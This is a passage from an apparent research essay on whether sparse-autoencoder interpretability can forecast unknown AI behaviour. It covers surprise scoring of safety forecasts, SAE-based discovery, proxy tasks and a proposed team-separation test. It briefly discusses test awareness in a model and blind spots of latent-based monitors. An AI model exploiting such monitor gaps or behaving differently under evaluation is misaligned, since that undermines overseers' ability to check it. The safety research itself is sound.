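The averages use the true coverage of 10%. For the two forecasts that involve an inspection, they include the 0.9% of cases in which inspectors find the mechanism, so it causes no surprise later. Even this poor inspection slightly reduces the average surprise if the forecaster interprets it correctly, but a forecaster who trusts it too much is more surprised on average than one who had no inspection. A partial explanation can therefore make unknown behaviour more surprising even if everything in it is true, because the forecaster may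 underestimate how much it leaves out.

The overconfident forecaster will usually seem to have done better, because nine times out of ten there is no mechanism, and a forecast of 1.6% then looks more accurate than one of 9.2%. The extra surprise comes only in the rare case where a mechanism exists, so a developer could issue many overconfident clean reports before anyone noticed a problem.

The squared errors used earlier to compare two forecasters would also partly hide it. If the mechanism exists, a forecast of 1.6% has a squared error of 0.97 and one of 9.2% has 0.82, a modest difference. Surprise in bits has no upper limit, so it penalises a forecaster much more heavily for nearly ruling out something that then happens. That is appropriate for a safety claim, whose main purpose is to rule things out.

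An alarm that runs during use could limit the damage by flagging inputs that the dictionary fits badly. For those inputs, the forecaster can go back from 1.6% to an estimate of 10% or more. But the alarm and the inspection use the same dictionary, so both could miss a mechanism that combines familiar features in a new way.

### Looking for causes that nobody suspected

An explanation that can't rule out unknown behaviour may still help people find it. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery. They distinguish tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting harmful intent, from tasks that look for unknown ones, such as finding which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. SAEs mostly do worse than simpler methods on the first kind. On the headline task,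 SAEs produced hypotheses that held up more often, and that human raters found more helpful, than those from alternatives such as prompting a language model.

By this argument, a faulty dictionary can still be good for discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome. They no longer need the latent, so it doesn't matter much if it was inactive on some relevant headlines. A monitor that relies on the same latent every day can miss relevant cases whenever the latent is inactive.

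Peng and colleagues, however, use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept may be as ordinary as surprise. The researcher still has to supply the question and usually a measured outcome, such as clicks. SAEs used this way can reveal an unexpected cause of something people already measure, but they are less help with an outcome nobody has thought to measure.

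One of the paper's examples is nevertheless close to a forecast. Developers train models on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and researchers used SAEs to find which features of an answer predicted those judgments. In some of this data, people tended to prefer toxic answers and to mark down answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer who learned this before training could predict that the model would pick up the same preferences. As with persona vectors, the prediction would be based on the training data.

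Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with other methods, as Kantamneni and Engels did with ordinary probes, though it took more work. They think the probes might have missed an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important in the data. Speed and convenience help when an audit has a deadline, but nobody has yet measured how large these advantages are.

Researchers also disagree about how much of interpretability's value lies in finding the unexpected. Marks puts the share at perhaps 35%. He expects more from overseeing a model's thinking when the danger is known but no data isolates it. For example, a model's answers might reflect what it believes or what it predicts people will believe, and these answers would be identical wherever people can't tell the difference. One commenter questioned whether such cases would arise often, since a developer willing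 to invest in interpretability could also invest in collecting better data. Marks also doubts that exhaustive explanations are worth much more than vague ones, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

Nanda's team regards near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach and now works on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a more important goal and give objective feedback today. Its leading example is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked despite a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed. SAEs also remain in use elsewhere, and a contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still calls them a valuable tool.

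Critics of the pragmatic programme worry that it will discourage basic science. One commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Unknown behaviour raises a more specific problem. People must be able to set and score each proxy task, so a method could do well on all of them and still fail on behaviour that nobody thought to test.

Developers can reduce this difficulty by separating the people who set the tasks from the people who make the forecasts. One team could train models on unusual data or put them in unusual situations, while a second studies the models' features and writes down probabilities for what they will do. A third team would make its own forecasts without access to the internals. Comparing the two forecasting teams' surprise, measured in bits, would show whether the features helped. It would also penalise the second team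 for mistaking a gap in its feature dictionary for evidence of safety. The test would still be limited to what the first team could invent, but the forecasters would face behaviour unknown to them.
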